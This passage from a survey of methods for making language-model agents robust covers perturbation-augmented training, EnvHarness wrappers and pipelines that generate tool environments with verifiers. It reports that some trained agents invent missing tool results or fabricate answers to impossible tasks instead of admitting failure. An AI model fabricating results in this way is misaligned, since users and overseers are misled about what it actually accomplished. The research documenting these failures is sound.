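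The paper summarizes each row as the percentage change in total score when text is added. For the warmed-up model trained in WebShop, the total rises from 39.8 to 53.1, an increase of 33.4%. The paper's other two percentages for the warmed-up model, +7.0% and +5.7%, also match the scores in the table. For the original model, the table prints gains of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5% for training in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, but the scores give gains of 19.9%, 22.0% and 29.6%. The scores are the safer guide to the size of the gains.

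The researchers conclude that the amount of information in a state is a cause of robustness, but the experiment supports their method better than this explanation. SciWorld's long descriptions mention many wires, batteries and switches that the agent may need, while the added sentences are useless by design. Learning to ignore useless text and learning to use a lot of relevant text may be different skills, and the experiment only trained agents to ignore useless text.

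### Warm-up and step-by-step reasoning

The warm-up limited the damage in environments that its recordings covered. Training in Sokoban cut the original model's WebShop score by 56%, from 34.4% to 15.0%, but cut the warmed-up model's score by only 11%. The WebShop recordings were the model's own attempts, with the bad ones left in, so exposure to how the shop behaves seems to have been enough to limit the loss.

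The pattern reversed in Sokoban, which was not in the recordings. After training in WebShop, the original model's Sokoban score barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%, while the warmed-up model's fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. The researchers conclude that a developer who does not know where an agent will work should keep the warm-up short and its data as broad as possible. Sokoban is the only environment outside the recordings that supports this advice, and its scores are low enough that chance could have affected the comparison.

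Whether the agent reasoned before acting had larger effects. In the main experiments, it wrote out its reasoning before every action. When the researchers turned this off, the warmed-up agent trained in ALFWorld solved 1.0% of WebShop tasks instead of 30.5%. Trained agents that did not reason scored lower than those that did in 13 of 17 comparisons, and three of the four exceptions were in Sokoban.

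A developer who tested only in the training environment could easily have missed this. The original model reached 77.0% in ALFWorld without reasoning and 73.0% with it. In Sokoban, the warmed-up model gained 60.7 points without reasoning and 35.7 with it, but without reasoning it scored lower in the other three environments. The researchers suggest that an agent that acts directly picks up shortcuts specific to one environment, much as an agent might learn to click the third button on every page. The percentages printed for this experiment are also unreliable. Some show falls of more than 200%, but a success rate can't fall by more than 100%. For the warmed-up model trained in Sokoban, the printed fall is 216.5%, but the fall calculated from the scores is 36%.

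### When tools change or fail

Changes in real software, such as a renamed tool or a service that stops responding, mislead the agent about how the environment works, which Meta's added text never does. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this problem OpenAgent. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, they studied it in a sandbox where they could make such changes one at a time.

The agent answers questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools. To find the location of a place from its phone number, for example, it must look up the name and then the coordinates, because no single tool does both. The researchers replaced all names and phone numbers with random ones so that a model could not answer from memory. There are 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks about different places, and each takes one to six steps.

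The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used recordings of successful attempts, and reinforcement learning used GRPO, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for correct formatting. Before training, the model solved 29.3% of the unchanged test tasks. The table shows how the trained agents did after each change. Ranges cover three separate tests, each with a different tool altered.

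| What changes | Example | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Query | Irrelevant chat surrounds the request | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Actions | A random code replaces a tool's name | 60.2–68.4 | 79.2–91.0 |
| Actions | A familiar tool's description now rules out its old use | 40.8–57.1 | 64.3–73.5 |
| Actions | Lookups work only in the reverse order | 39.7 | 43.6 |
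| Observations | Results arrive as plain text, not structured data | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Observations | A tool returns nothing | 45.8–62.2 | 50.0–69.2 |
| Observations | An error message names a replacement tool | 48.9–65.1 | 88.5–90.0 |
| Domain | Medical facilities replace general places | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Reinforcement learning produced the more robust agent in most tests. The gap was widest when an error message pointed to another tool. In the transcripts, the agent trained by reinforcement learning tended to switch to the new tool, while the fine-tuned agent often carried on as if the call had succeeded and invented the missing result. This may be because the fine-tuned agent had seen only recordings in which every call worked, so it never had to read the response during training, whereas an agent that ignores errors during reinforcement learning loses reward.

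This advantage has limits. Both agents did badly when a tool returned nothing, which gave them no hint about what to do next. Both also failed when the order of the lookups was reversed, even though the tool descriptions stated the new order. When a task was impossible because a necessary tool had failed and had no substitute, the fine-tuned agent almost never refused to answer. The other agent often acknowledged the failure but still made up an answer. Lv and colleagues blame the reward, since every training task had a solution and training never rewarded refusing.

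In the test closest to Meta's experiment, adding irrelevant pleasantries to the request lowered the score of the agent trained by reinforcement learning by 30 points, but that of the fine-tuned agent by only 7. Reinforcement learning on clean text evidently does not teach an agent to ignore irrelevant text, so augmentation could help.

The medical test is a smaller change than the word "domain" implies, because each of the 12 tools has an exact medical counterpart and the chain of lookups is the same. It is closer to changed rules than to an unfamiliar line of work among the three distances of transfer.

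### Training on things going wrong

Lv and colleagues then tried to repair the fine-tuned agent with *perturbation-augmented fine-tuning*, which mixes altered recordings with clean ones:

D = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α · G(D_clean)

A program, G, alters recordings from D_clean, the set of successful recordings. The share of altered recordings, α, is normally 0.3. G can insert an unexpected response partway through a recording, such as a notice that a tool has been replaced, followed by an action that deals with it. It can also insert a fatal error followed by a refusal to answer, or rename tools and reword their documentation. Only the first two changes add new behaviour for the agent to imitate, because the right course of action stays the same when tools are renamed.

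The researchers evaluated the method on what they considered the hardest test of each type. The first three columns show the percentage change in accuracy compared with unchanged tasks, after 800 training steps. The last column shows how often the agent refused a task that had become impossible.

| Training data | Misleading description | Replacement tool | Reversed order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
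| Clean recordings only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| All three changes | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |
| Unexpected responses only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |

The gains are large, and each kind of change mainly protects against the problem it resembles. Training on unexpected responses taught the agent to recover from errors but not to recognize errors it could not recover from. Renaming was an exception. It also helped with the reversed order, apparently because it forced the agent to read the descriptions. The share of altered recordings, α, mattered less. Results were somewhat worse at 0.2, and raising α to 0.4 brought no further benefit.

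When an error message offered a replacement tool, the agent still solved nearly as many tasks as usual. It could therefore tell a recoverable failure from a fatal one, and did not achieve its 99.6% by refusing whenever it saw an error.

It is unclear how far this would carry over to new kinds of problems. Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without using the specific variations in the test set, but they designed the method after studying the failures, and both the training data and the tests include replaced tools and fatal errors. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to handle new examples of problems its developers anticipated, but it does not test problems they left out.

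Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. After only 200 training steps, the method appears to make agents *better* at the altered tasks than at normal ones, by 23% to 29%. But at that stage, the agent trained with ordinary fine-tuning scored only 65.6% on normal tasks, and even padding the request with irrelevant text raised its score to 84.7%. The comparison therefore reflects a weak starting point more than robustness. In the test with reversed lookups, the paper's detailed results show the clean-trained agent's score falling by 52%, from 82.3% to 39.7%, but its summary gives 28.0%, so the size of the improvement in that test is unclear.

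Reinforcement learning on unaltered tasks already achieves some of the same robustness. When an error message named a replacement tool, the agent trained this way lost between 1% and 3% of its accuracy, slightly less than the agent trained on altered recordings. With the misleading description, however, it lost 30%, while the agent trained on altered recordings lost only 4%. Lv and colleagues applied their alterations only to supervised fine-tuning, so combining them with reinforcement learning is an obvious next step. They also replaced one sandbox tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained the two agents that had not used altered recordings, which showed much the same weaknesses as before. They did not repeat that check with the altered recordings, so the evidence that altered recordings help comes from one model in one small synthetic world.

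## How can the start, rules and length of an existing environment be changed automatically?

Irrelevant text and renamed tools change how a task looks to the agent. With a little more work, a developer can also change where the task starts, what the agent's commands do and how long the task lasts, without writing a new environment. Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google, built EnvHarness to do this. It is a software layer that sits between the agent and an existing environment and leaves the environment's code unchanged. The agent still calls reset() to begin and step() to act, but the layer can alter an action before the environment receives it, or a response before the agent sees it. The original verifier still decides whether the agent has succeeded.

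### Stage, Contract and Chain

Huang and colleagues describe an environment as E = (S, A, O, T, R, s₀). S, A and O are its states, actions and observations, T gives the next state, R is the verifier's reward, and s₀ is the starting state. A component w turns E into a new environment, E′ = w(E).

A *Stage* changes the starting state by carrying out a list of actions a₁, …, aₖ before the agent's first turn:

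s₀′ = T(… T(T(s₀, a₁), a₂) …, aₖ)

In the mug task, a Stage's actions could be to pick up the mug, open a drawer, put the mug inside and shut the drawer, so that the agent has to search for a mug that would otherwise be in plain view. Another Stage could make the task easier by washing the mug in advance. Because a Stage uses only the environment's own actions, the agent always starts in a state that the environment can reach.

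A *Contract* rewrites the interaction with up to three functions:

(A′, O′, T′) = (f_A(A), f_O(O), f_T(T))

For instance, f_A could remove the commands that take the agent straight to a piece of furniture, so it has to move step by step. f_O could cut the room description to two sentences, and f_T could make washing fail unless the agent is holding the mug.

A *Chain* joins the environment E to another one, E_ext, using a rule g: E′ = g(E, E_ext). For example, after putting the mug on the desk, the agent might have to heat a potato and put it on the countertop, with a single step limit for both tasks. It earns the reward only if both verifiers return success.

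Components can be stacked, as in E′ = w_chain(w_contract(w_stage(E))), and the order matters. Suppose a Stage hides the mug in a closed drawer and a Contract removes the command for opening drawers. If the Stage is innermost, it hides the mug before the Contract applies, and the task is impossible because the agent can't open the drawer. If the Contract is innermost, it also restricts the Stage, which can take the mug but not open the drawer, so the task is easy because the agent starts with the mug in its hand. Similarly, a Contract inside a Chain affects only the mug task, while one around the Chain affects the potato task too.

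### How a model writes and tests the changes

A developer could write these components by hand, but a second program, EnvRigger, has a language model write them to suit a particular agent and task:

1. *Observe.* EnvRigger runs the agent five times on the unmodified task.
2. *Diagnose.* The model reads the attempts and looks for a weakness, such as repeating an action that has already failed.
3. *Write.* It writes one or more components aimed at that weakness. For an agent that submits code without testing it, the model wrote a Contract that rejects any submission until the agent has run the tests.
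4. *Validate.* EnvRigger runs the agent five more times in the changed environment, and the model accepts, revises or rejects the change.

The model bases this decision on the success rate, the kinds of failure and the number of timeouts across multiple attempts. It rejects a change that makes the task impossible or leaves it trivial. If the change moved the success rate in the right direction but by too much or too little, the model keeps the same kind of change and adjusts its strength. Otherwise it tries a different kind. After five unsuccessful rounds, the task gets no component.

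Changing an environment automatically can produce tasks of a chosen difficulty. Huang and colleagues aimed for success rates between 40% and 60% on 100 ALFWorld tasks, most of which the agent either always or never solved. The share of tasks in that range rose from 6% to 80%. Such tasks suit GRPO, which needs both successes and failures to learn from. But five attempts may not distinguish a hard task from an impossible one, because an agent that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all five 59% of the time.

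### Written advice for a frozen model

In the main experiments, the agent's weights never change. A language model reads the agent's practice attempts and writes *skills*, short pieces of advice such as "check whether a container is open before taking something from it". The agent gets relevant skills in its prompt when it attempts new, unmodified tasks. The same model acts as agent, designer and skill writer, so the advice doesn't come from a stronger model.

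The table gives success rates without skills, with skills from the original environments, and with skills from the reshaped ones. WebArena tests whether agents can use websites, SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, and the last two benchmarks test office work.

| Test | No skills | Original | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar settings | 62.6 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| ALFWorld, unseen settings | 60.7 | 61.4 | 70.4 |
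| WebArena | 38.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.7 | 49.9 | 52.6 |
| OfficeQA | 54.2 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 46.4 | 45.9 | 49.2 |

Practice in the original environments produced little useful advice outside software, but reshaping the environments improved results on every benchmark. The largest gain was nine points, in unseen ALFWorld settings. The gains on WebArena, SWE-bench Verified and OfficeQA were only about as large as the variation between runs, so the consistent improvement across benchmarks is better evidence than any one of these gains.

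Huang and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench Verified experiment with four models whose success rates without skills ranged from 30.7% to 67.2%. For each model, the success rate was 2.7 to 3.7 points higher with skills from reshaped environments than with skills from the original ones. Stronger models did not appear to benefit less.

The unseen ALFWorld settings contain the same six types of task as training, only in new rooms, although Huang and colleagues call them out-of-distribution. A harder test left one type of task out of practice and then measured the agent's success on it. Averaged over the six types, success rose from 60.6% with skills from the original environments to 63.7% with skills from the reshaped ones, an increase a third the size of the nine-point gain. Success rose by 16.4 points on cleaning tasks but fell by 8.7 points on heating tasks.

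### Training the weights instead

Huang and colleagues also used GRPO to train the weights of Qwen3-8B-base, an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy only in the original environments and another only in reshaped ones, then evaluated both on the same unmodified tests.

| Test | Original | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar settings | 81.4 | 87.9 |
| ALFWorld, unseen settings | 89.6 | 88.8 |
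| WebShop, success rate | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| WebShop, average score | 75.6 | 79.2 |

Here the nine-point advantage in unseen settings disappears. The scores there correspond to a drop from 120 to 119 successes out of 134 tasks. In familiar settings, they correspond to a rise from 114 to 123 successes out of 140. That gain of about six points is uncertain because the margin of error is about eight points. Each condition also had only one training run.

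This result is no evidence that reshaping makes trained weights more robust, but the test was very unlikely to show such an effect, because the agent trained in the original environments already did better in unseen settings than in familiar ones and had no generalization gap to close. The frozen model failed almost 40% of the unseen tasks, which left much more room for good advice to help. The two experiments also used different models, so the difference in results may not be due only to training weights in one and writing advice in the other.

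*From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests trained weights more strictly. Its model had to plan paths for several characters across a grid with holes, without letting them collide. After each round of training, the model read a summary of its own failures and changed the settings of the program that generates the grids. These settings control the mix of grid sizes, the share of holes and how often a character has to wait for another. Every training grid had two characters. The tests used the same task with three, four or five characters, which requires more coordination. The model found valid paths in 51.7%, 33.1% and 18.7% of these tests, compared with 40.4%, 26.7% and 15.1% for a model trained with random settings.

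*Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to simulated homes, where a language model analyses a robot's route and then moves objects. Its experiments produce the changed homes but do not train an agent in them.

### Hints that disappear before the test

A Contract can usefully add help as well as obstacles. In *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote error messages by hand. When an agent tries to book a flight with made-up airport codes, the original environment reports only that no route is available. The revised message explains that the codes are invalid, which suggests looking them up first. They removed these hints for the last stage of training.

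This method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL V3, a test of tool use, from 7.0% to 36.9%, compared with 17.4% for direct reinforcement learning. The score rose from 32.0% to 36.9% after the hints were removed, so the agent did not depend on them. But the method also introduced harder tasks gradually and rewarded partial progress, so the hints explain only part of the gain. Most scores on benchmarks outside the training set improved. One model rose from 9.0% to 14.0% in web search but fell from 22.8% to 19.6% in tests of memory.

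*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) automates the hints. A program sorts each failure into a category, such as calling a tool unnecessarily, and adds general advice about the most frequent categories to what the agent reads. It also gives some attempts more weight in training, depending on how they failed. Like EnvHarness, SEAL leaves the verifier unchanged, and it removes all hints before testing. The same 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% on BFCL V3 with SEAL and 30.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

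The benefit carried over to tools the agent had not trained with. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, ordinary training raised the average score from 16.1% to 17.2%, and SEAL raised it to 20.8%. This is cross-domain transfer in trained weights, although the scores are low.

Adapting the hints to the agent's failures helped only in combination with the new weighting, when the agent scored 40.3%. With ordinary weighting, it scored 34.8% with fixed hints and 34.5% with adaptive ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that hints help the agent sometimes succeed on tasks it had always failed, and that the new weighting can then use the mixed results. The comparison used one run per condition and 400 test tasks, so a score near 35% has a margin of error of almost five points.

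### Starting near the goal

A Stage can shorten a task by completing its early steps. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) start the agent near the end of a recorded successful attempt, perhaps at the desk with a clean mug in hand. Once the agent succeeds reliably, they move the start a few steps back, and they repeat this until the agent begins where the task normally does. Training then branches out from situations the agent reaches by itself, because the agent will not always follow the recorded route.

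On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 68.8% with the backward stage alone and 74.7% with both stages. Giving separate credit for reaching a promising situation and for finishing the task from there raised this to 80.2%. Du and colleagues report results by type of task, not by how unfamiliar the setting is, so the method's effect on transfer is unknown.

The best starting point is also hard to choose. *Where It Breaks* (2026) found that, in training on Pac-Man, small changes in where a game restarted could make the rest of the game much easier, so it used such restarts only in the final stage of training. *State2State* (2026) changes the goal instead. It explores an environment, picks a state it has reached, and makes that state the agent's target. The verifier only has to compare the final state with the target.

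### Making tasks longer

Huang and colleagues tested Chain separately because EnvRigger cannot easily observe what happens inside joined environments. They paired software tasks at random, extracted skills, and gave the skills to an agent working on single tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of skills | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 53.6 |
| Original environments | 49.9 | 55.0 |
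| Stage and Contract | 52.6 | 49.6 |
| Chain | 49.6 | 42.0 |
| All three | 54.3 | 43.1 |

Skills from Chain made the agent faster than skills from the original environments did, but not more successful. One Chain skill is to accept a "good enough" solution to the first task to save steps for the second, which may explain both results. The tests contained no joined tasks, so they don't show whether Chain helps with longer work.

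The two parts of a random pair are also unrelated, while real jobs often require the agent to use one result in the next step. *h1* (2025) trains models on short problems joined into chains of dependent steps. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) does this with tasks that use tools. For example, the agent might have to book a restaurant that suits both a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. The system looks for things that two environments have in common, such as cities, makes the records agree, and writes new checks for the combined task. It keeps a task only if an agent solves it at least twice in five attempts.

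An 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of general assistant work, after training on combined environments than after training on single ones (20.0% against 15.4%). Combined training also led to slightly higher scores on a shopping benchmark (7.5% against 6.7%). On τ²-bench, it produced a better score than single-environment training (11.5% against 8.8%), but only matched the untrained model. In a separate evaluation, the full training programme raised success by 28 points on familiar pairings of environments and by 16 points on new pairings of the same environments. These tasks are more realistic than random chains, but they lack Chain's main advantage, which is that people have already written the verifiers.

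### The limits of a wrapper

A Stage works only if reset() restores exactly the same state every time. This rules out live services, where actions such as sending an email can't be undone, and physical robots, whose surroundings don't reset themselves. Du and colleagues' method has the same limitation because it restarts the agent partway through a task.

An unchanged verifier also doesn't guarantee a fair task, as the mug in the unopenable drawer shows. Validation catches many such cases, but it requires a lot of practice by the agent. Reshaping ALFWorld took 228 million tokens, nearly all of them for the agent's attempts. EnvRigger can also run out of useful changes. By the third round on software tasks, the agent solved about a third of the training tasks every time, and every attempt to make these harder either had no effect or made them impossible. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains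 agents to recover from tool failures, criticizes an earlier method for not controlling whether tasks stay solvable.

Some accepted changes add artificial problems. One Contract made pytest, a standard tool for testing code, appear not to be installed, and the agent learned to start it from inside Python. Learning this workaround is useful only if pytest is sometimes broken in real work. Too many artificial failures can also slow learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that when tools failed at random during training, a 3-billion-parameter model coped with occasional errors but learned more slowly and less steadily when 10% of calls failed.

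Some evidence suggests that training on one kind of disturbance helps with another. In *AgentRobustBench*, training on altered tool descriptions and similar changes closed about 27% of the performance gap caused by tools failing during use, even though no tools failed during training. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) presents the same task through several versions of its tools and trains the model to behave consistently across them.

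Wrappers don't change the environment underneath. EnvHarness can hide a mug or disable a command, but it can't add a working dishwasher. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) changes the environment itself, using a language model to plan which tools and data to add, connect or remove. For example, to let customers of an online shop pay later, it adds financing records, eligibility rules and new checkout tools. Unlike a wrapper, it has to ensure that these additions work together.

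## How do language models write new environments whose results can be checked?

When a language model writes a whole environment, it has to produce data, tools, tasks and a verifier that are consistent with one another. A task is useless for training if it refers to a record that doesn't exist, and harmful if the verifier rejects correct solutions. Most pipelines therefore have the model write ordinary code, run it, and discard what fails. They follow roughly the same steps: choose a theme, create a database or file system, write tools, test the tools, create tasks, write a verifier and filter the results.

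### A library service, step by step

Suppose the theme is a public library's loans desk. The model first writes a database with tables for members, copies (one row for each physical book) and loans. It then fills them with made-up records. For example, Ana Ruiz has *Emma* and *Middlemarch* on loan, and two copies of *Dracula* are on the shelf.

Next, the model writes three tools as short Python functions. `search(text)` lists matching members, copies and open loans. `return_copy(copy_id)` closes a loan, and `lend_copy(copy_id, member_id)` opens one. A test might call `lend_copy` for a copy that is already on loan, and check that the tool rejects the request and leaves the database unchanged.

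The task is a request in ordinary language: "Ana Ruiz is returning *Emma* and would like to borrow *Dracula*." The agent sees this request and the tool descriptions, but it can read the database only through the tools. When the agent finishes, the verifier inspects the database.

| Check | At the start | After a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's loan of *Emma* | Open | Closed |
| Ana's open loans of *Dracula* | 0 | 1 |
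| All other loans, including *Middlemarch* | As recorded | Unchanged |

Without the third check, an agent that returned both of Ana's books would pass. The checks don't depend on the order of the tool calls, so the agent can lend *Dracula* before or after it takes back *Emma*. A verifier that compared the agent's calls with one recorded solution would wrongly fail one of these orders.

To filter the tasks, an existing agent then attempts each one several times, and the pipeline discards those it never completes.

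### Agent-World: data from the web and tasks from random walks

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools in this way. The environments' themes come from tool documentation in open datasets, companies' specifications for new products, and published descriptions of tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software.

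Most pipelines have a model invent the data. Dong and colleagues argue that the web already contains plenty of realistic structured data, so they send an agent to find it. The agent uses a search engine, a browser and tools for running code to collect data on a theme, and expands the collection over several rounds. The files range from spreadsheets and web pages to SQL databases. For the library, such an agent could find a real catalogue, but it would have to invent the members and their loans, because libraries don't publish them.

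A coding agent then writes the tools and several tests for each one. A tool is kept if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests, and an environment needs at least one working tool and one valid test. This rule is lenient enough to keep a version of lend_copy that passes five of its nine tests, even if it fails the other four because it lends books that are already on loan. But a stricter rule would also remove some good tools, because the coding agent can make mistakes in the tests too.

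The pipeline creates tasks by working backwards from a solution. A language model first assigns a weight to the connection between each pair of tools. The weight is 3 if the second tool needs something that only the first provides, 2 if the second tool could also get it elsewhere, and 1 if the tools are unrelated. In the library, return_copy and lend_copy both need a copy's ID from search, so the connections from search to these tools have a weight of 3. The connection from return_copy to lend_copy might have a weight of 2, because the reply to a return could include the member's ID, which search also provides.

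The pipeline then generates a task as follows:

1. It takes a random walk from tool to tool, favouring connections with higher weights. If the probabilities are proportional to the weights, a walk that has reached return_copy is twice as likely to continue to lend_copy as to go back to search.
2. It fills in the details of each call, using earlier results or values from the database. A model removes redundant calls.
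3. A model drafts a request that these calls would satisfy, without naming any tools or tables.
4. The pipeline runs the calls and records the results. The model revises the request to fit them, and writes the correct answer and a list of criteria for judging attempts.
5. An agent attempts the task five times. The task stays if at least two attempts reach a consistent answer.

Because the calls have already run, the task has at least one solution. The developers can make tasks harder by lengthening the walk, choosing weaker connections more often, or making the request vaguer.

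A walk produces a fixed sequence, so it can't easily express a task such as "extend every loan that falls due on a public holiday". For tasks with loops and conditions, a model first writes the request, then a Python program that solves it, and then a script that checks the agent's answer and the state of the database. Here too, an agent has to succeed in at least two of five attempts.

A script decides whether the agent has solved a programmed task. For a task from a random walk, a language model judges each criterion separately, and the agent earns the reward only if it meets all of them.

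Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, one of ByteDance's strongest models, solved most of the finished tasks only once in ten attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the filter, because an agent with a 10% success rate has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts. Either the agent used for filtering was better at these tasks, or the pipeline made them harder after filtering.

### Which comes first, the tasks or the data?

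*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the tasks before the database. The model generates 1,000 themes from the names of 100 popular websites, keeping those in which users create and change records and removing near-duplicates. It writes ten tasks for each theme, then creates only the tables, records and tools that these tasks require. The average environment has 18.5 tables, 129 records, 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code.

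SQLite, a standard database program, stores the data and can enforce its own rules. In the library example, it could reject a loan to a member who doesn't exist, even if lend_copy didn't check for this. These rules also expose mistakes in the tools. Of the bugs Wang and colleagues examined by hand, 14% came from tool operations that the database forbids, and 44% came from unusual inputs that the code did not handle.

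If a component crashes, the pipeline sends the error message back to the model, which gets up to five tries to fix it. The first try worked more than 85% of the time. But code can run and still be wrong. Two language models reviewed 100 of the environments, and each model found bugs in most of them.

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) creates an environment's data before its new tasks. To choose themes, a model takes tasks from existing collections and infers what kind of system each would need. A request to renew a book, for example, implies a library. The model writes the environment as a single Python program that holds the data, the tools and rules such as a limit on the number of loans. It then fills in the starting data and writes tasks to suit them, so that a task is less likely to mention a book the library doesn't have.

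EnvScaler tests whether its tools behave correctly, not just whether they crash. One model calls the tools without seeing their code, and includes deliberate mistakes, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another model reads the tool's code, its reply and any change in the data, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. After 100 calls, the pipeline discards the environment if the tools behaved correctly in fewer than 85% of them. This left 191 environments, for which the pipeline generated about 7,000 tasks. Testing accounts for three-quarters of the cost of an environment.

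*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on hard tasks, with 1,078 in only ten environments. A model reads the documentation for a set of tools, works out what data they would need and writes the code, but leaves the data values blank. The pipeline then takes random walks through the tools, as Agent-World later did, and merges pairs of walks so that one task contains several requests. It also inserts steps in which the agent has to reason about earlier results, such as adding up the prices of several items. A model fills in the values last, so that they fit the task.

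### What counts as success

Suppose the library agent takes back *Emma* but forgets to lend *Dracula*. The three systems would score this attempt differently:

- EnvScaler writes a separate check for each condition and rewards the share that pass. With the library's three checks, the agent would earn two-thirds of the reward.
- Agent World Model has a category for partly completed tasks, which earn 0.1.
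- AutoForge runs its own solution, saves the resulting data and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's data match exactly. The agent would earn nothing.

Exact matching also works only if the task has one correct outcome. If the request doesn't specify which copy of *Dracula* Ana wants, either is correct, but an agent that lends her the second will fail if the saved solution used the first. Separate checks avoid this problem, but they can be too easy to pass. In the library example, an agent that does nothing passes the third check.

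AutoForge's agents also talk to a simulated user, which adds another source of error. If the simulated user gives false information or leaves out part of the request, the agent may fail even when it acts correctly. Cai and colleagues have a model look for the simulated user's mistakes and exclude the affected attempts from training. Without this step, the agent's average reward began to fall late in training.

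In Agent World Model, a language model makes the final judgment after reading the agent's actions and a program's report on how the database changed. Wang and colleagues argue that code alone is too rigid, because a generated environment may time out or fail to save a change. They compared three verifiers by training an 8-billion-parameter model with each. On BFCL V3, the model scored 55.5% when the judge saw only the agent's actions, 60.0% with code alone and 65.9% with both. Unlike the code-only verifier, the combined one also rewarded partial success, which may explain part of the difference between them.

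A model's verdict is less stable than a program's. When GPT-5.1 judged the same 100 attempts five times each, it gave inconsistent verdicts on 9% of them. The open model Qwen3.5 did so on 24%.

### Making tools and websites correct by design

Testing finds some of the faults in generated code. Two other systems restrict what the model can write, so that certain faults can't occur.

*Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) describes RandomWorld, a system that creates tools without having a language model write their code. It has 73 basic types of value, such as a month, a film title or a price. For each type, one small program produces random examples and another recognizes valid ones. To create a tool, the system picks types for its inputs and outputs, and a language model invents a plausible name and description. The model also rates how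 realistic each tool is, and only about 11% passed.

When an agent calls a tool, RandomWorld returns a random value of the right type and stores it so that the same call always gets the same reply. To create a task, it chains two to eight tools whose types match, then replaces any call that doesn't contribute to the final answer. A model then writes the instruction, and a model attempts the task to confirm that the instruction contains enough information.

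This guarantees that every tool returns the right kind of value, but as Song and colleagues point out, the method does not model the state of the environment. If an agent lent out the library's copy of *Dracula* and then repeated its search, it would get the same answer as before. The method is therefore better suited to looking things up and calculating with the results than to changing records.

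*AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) specifies each website in advance as a finite state machine, which lists the states the site can be in, the available actions and the exact result of each action. A state consists of the current page and a set of variables, such as the search text and the items in a basket. Each action has preconditions and effects. On a library website, for example, the "Lend" button would work only if the copy was available, and clicking it would mark the copy as on loan.

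One model proposes the state machine, another checks it (for instance, by confirming that every goal is reachable), and a third revises it. A coding model then builds the website, giving every button and text field the same label it has in the state machine.

Because every possible transition is known, the pipeline can find solutions without an agent. It uses breadth-first search, which tries all one-step paths, then all two-step paths, and so on until it reaches a goal. A program replays each path in a real browser and discards it if any step fails. A model then writes a request that each remaining path would satisfy. This produced 11,663 recorded solutions on 29 websites, averaging about 22 steps each. The replay confirms that a path works, but not that the request describes it accurately or that a real website would behave the same way.

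### Changing the rules themselves

The systems above mostly create business software, in which different tools act on different records. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) generates small game-like worlds with different rules. Each environment has three layers of code. The first contains the dynamics and rewards, the second controls how much of the world the agent can see, and the third presents what the agent sees as text or images. A developer can hide part of a maze without changing how movement works, or describe the same maze as a warehouse.

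The third layer also allows misleading descriptions. In some of the environments, poison restores health and water reduces it, so the agent has to learn from what happens and ignore what the words usually mean. In one experiment, the researchers took environments with sensible descriptions and reversed the wording but kept the rules the same, and performance fell by 68.8%.

AutoEnv first turns a theme into a structured specification, from which coding agents write the three layers, a program that generates levels and another that checks them. Each environment then has to pass three tests:

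1. A simple agent plays briefly to see whether the environment crashes or hangs. Of 100 environments, 90 passed.
2. The environment has to generate valid levels, with goals that an agent can reach. Of the remaining environments, 96.7% passed.
3. A weaker and a stronger language model both play. If the weaker one consistently earns more, the pipeline assumes that the rewards are close to random and discards the environment. This time, 74.7% passed.

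After these tests, 65 environments remained. The success rate was 60% for themes that a model wrote alone and 80% for themes that people had reviewed, so a little human review at the start prevented many failures. The last test is imperfect because the stronger model would still score higher about half the time in an environment with random rewards.

In their later position paper on environment scaling, Zhang and colleagues classify EnvScaler as mainly varying the interface and AutoEnv as varying the rules. They count a generated website as new tasks rather than a new environment if its developers have checked only the buttons and pages that particular tasks need, because the rest of the site may not work when an agent explores it.

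### Software projects and computer screens

Coding tasks are convenient to generate because many software projects already include tests. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) sets up an existing Python project so that it runs, then introduces bugs that make some of its tests fail. The agent must repair the code, and the same tests act as the verifier. The method produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. Tasks from the same project share code and tools and differ mainly in the bug, so by Zhang and colleagues' definition this is closer to task scaling.

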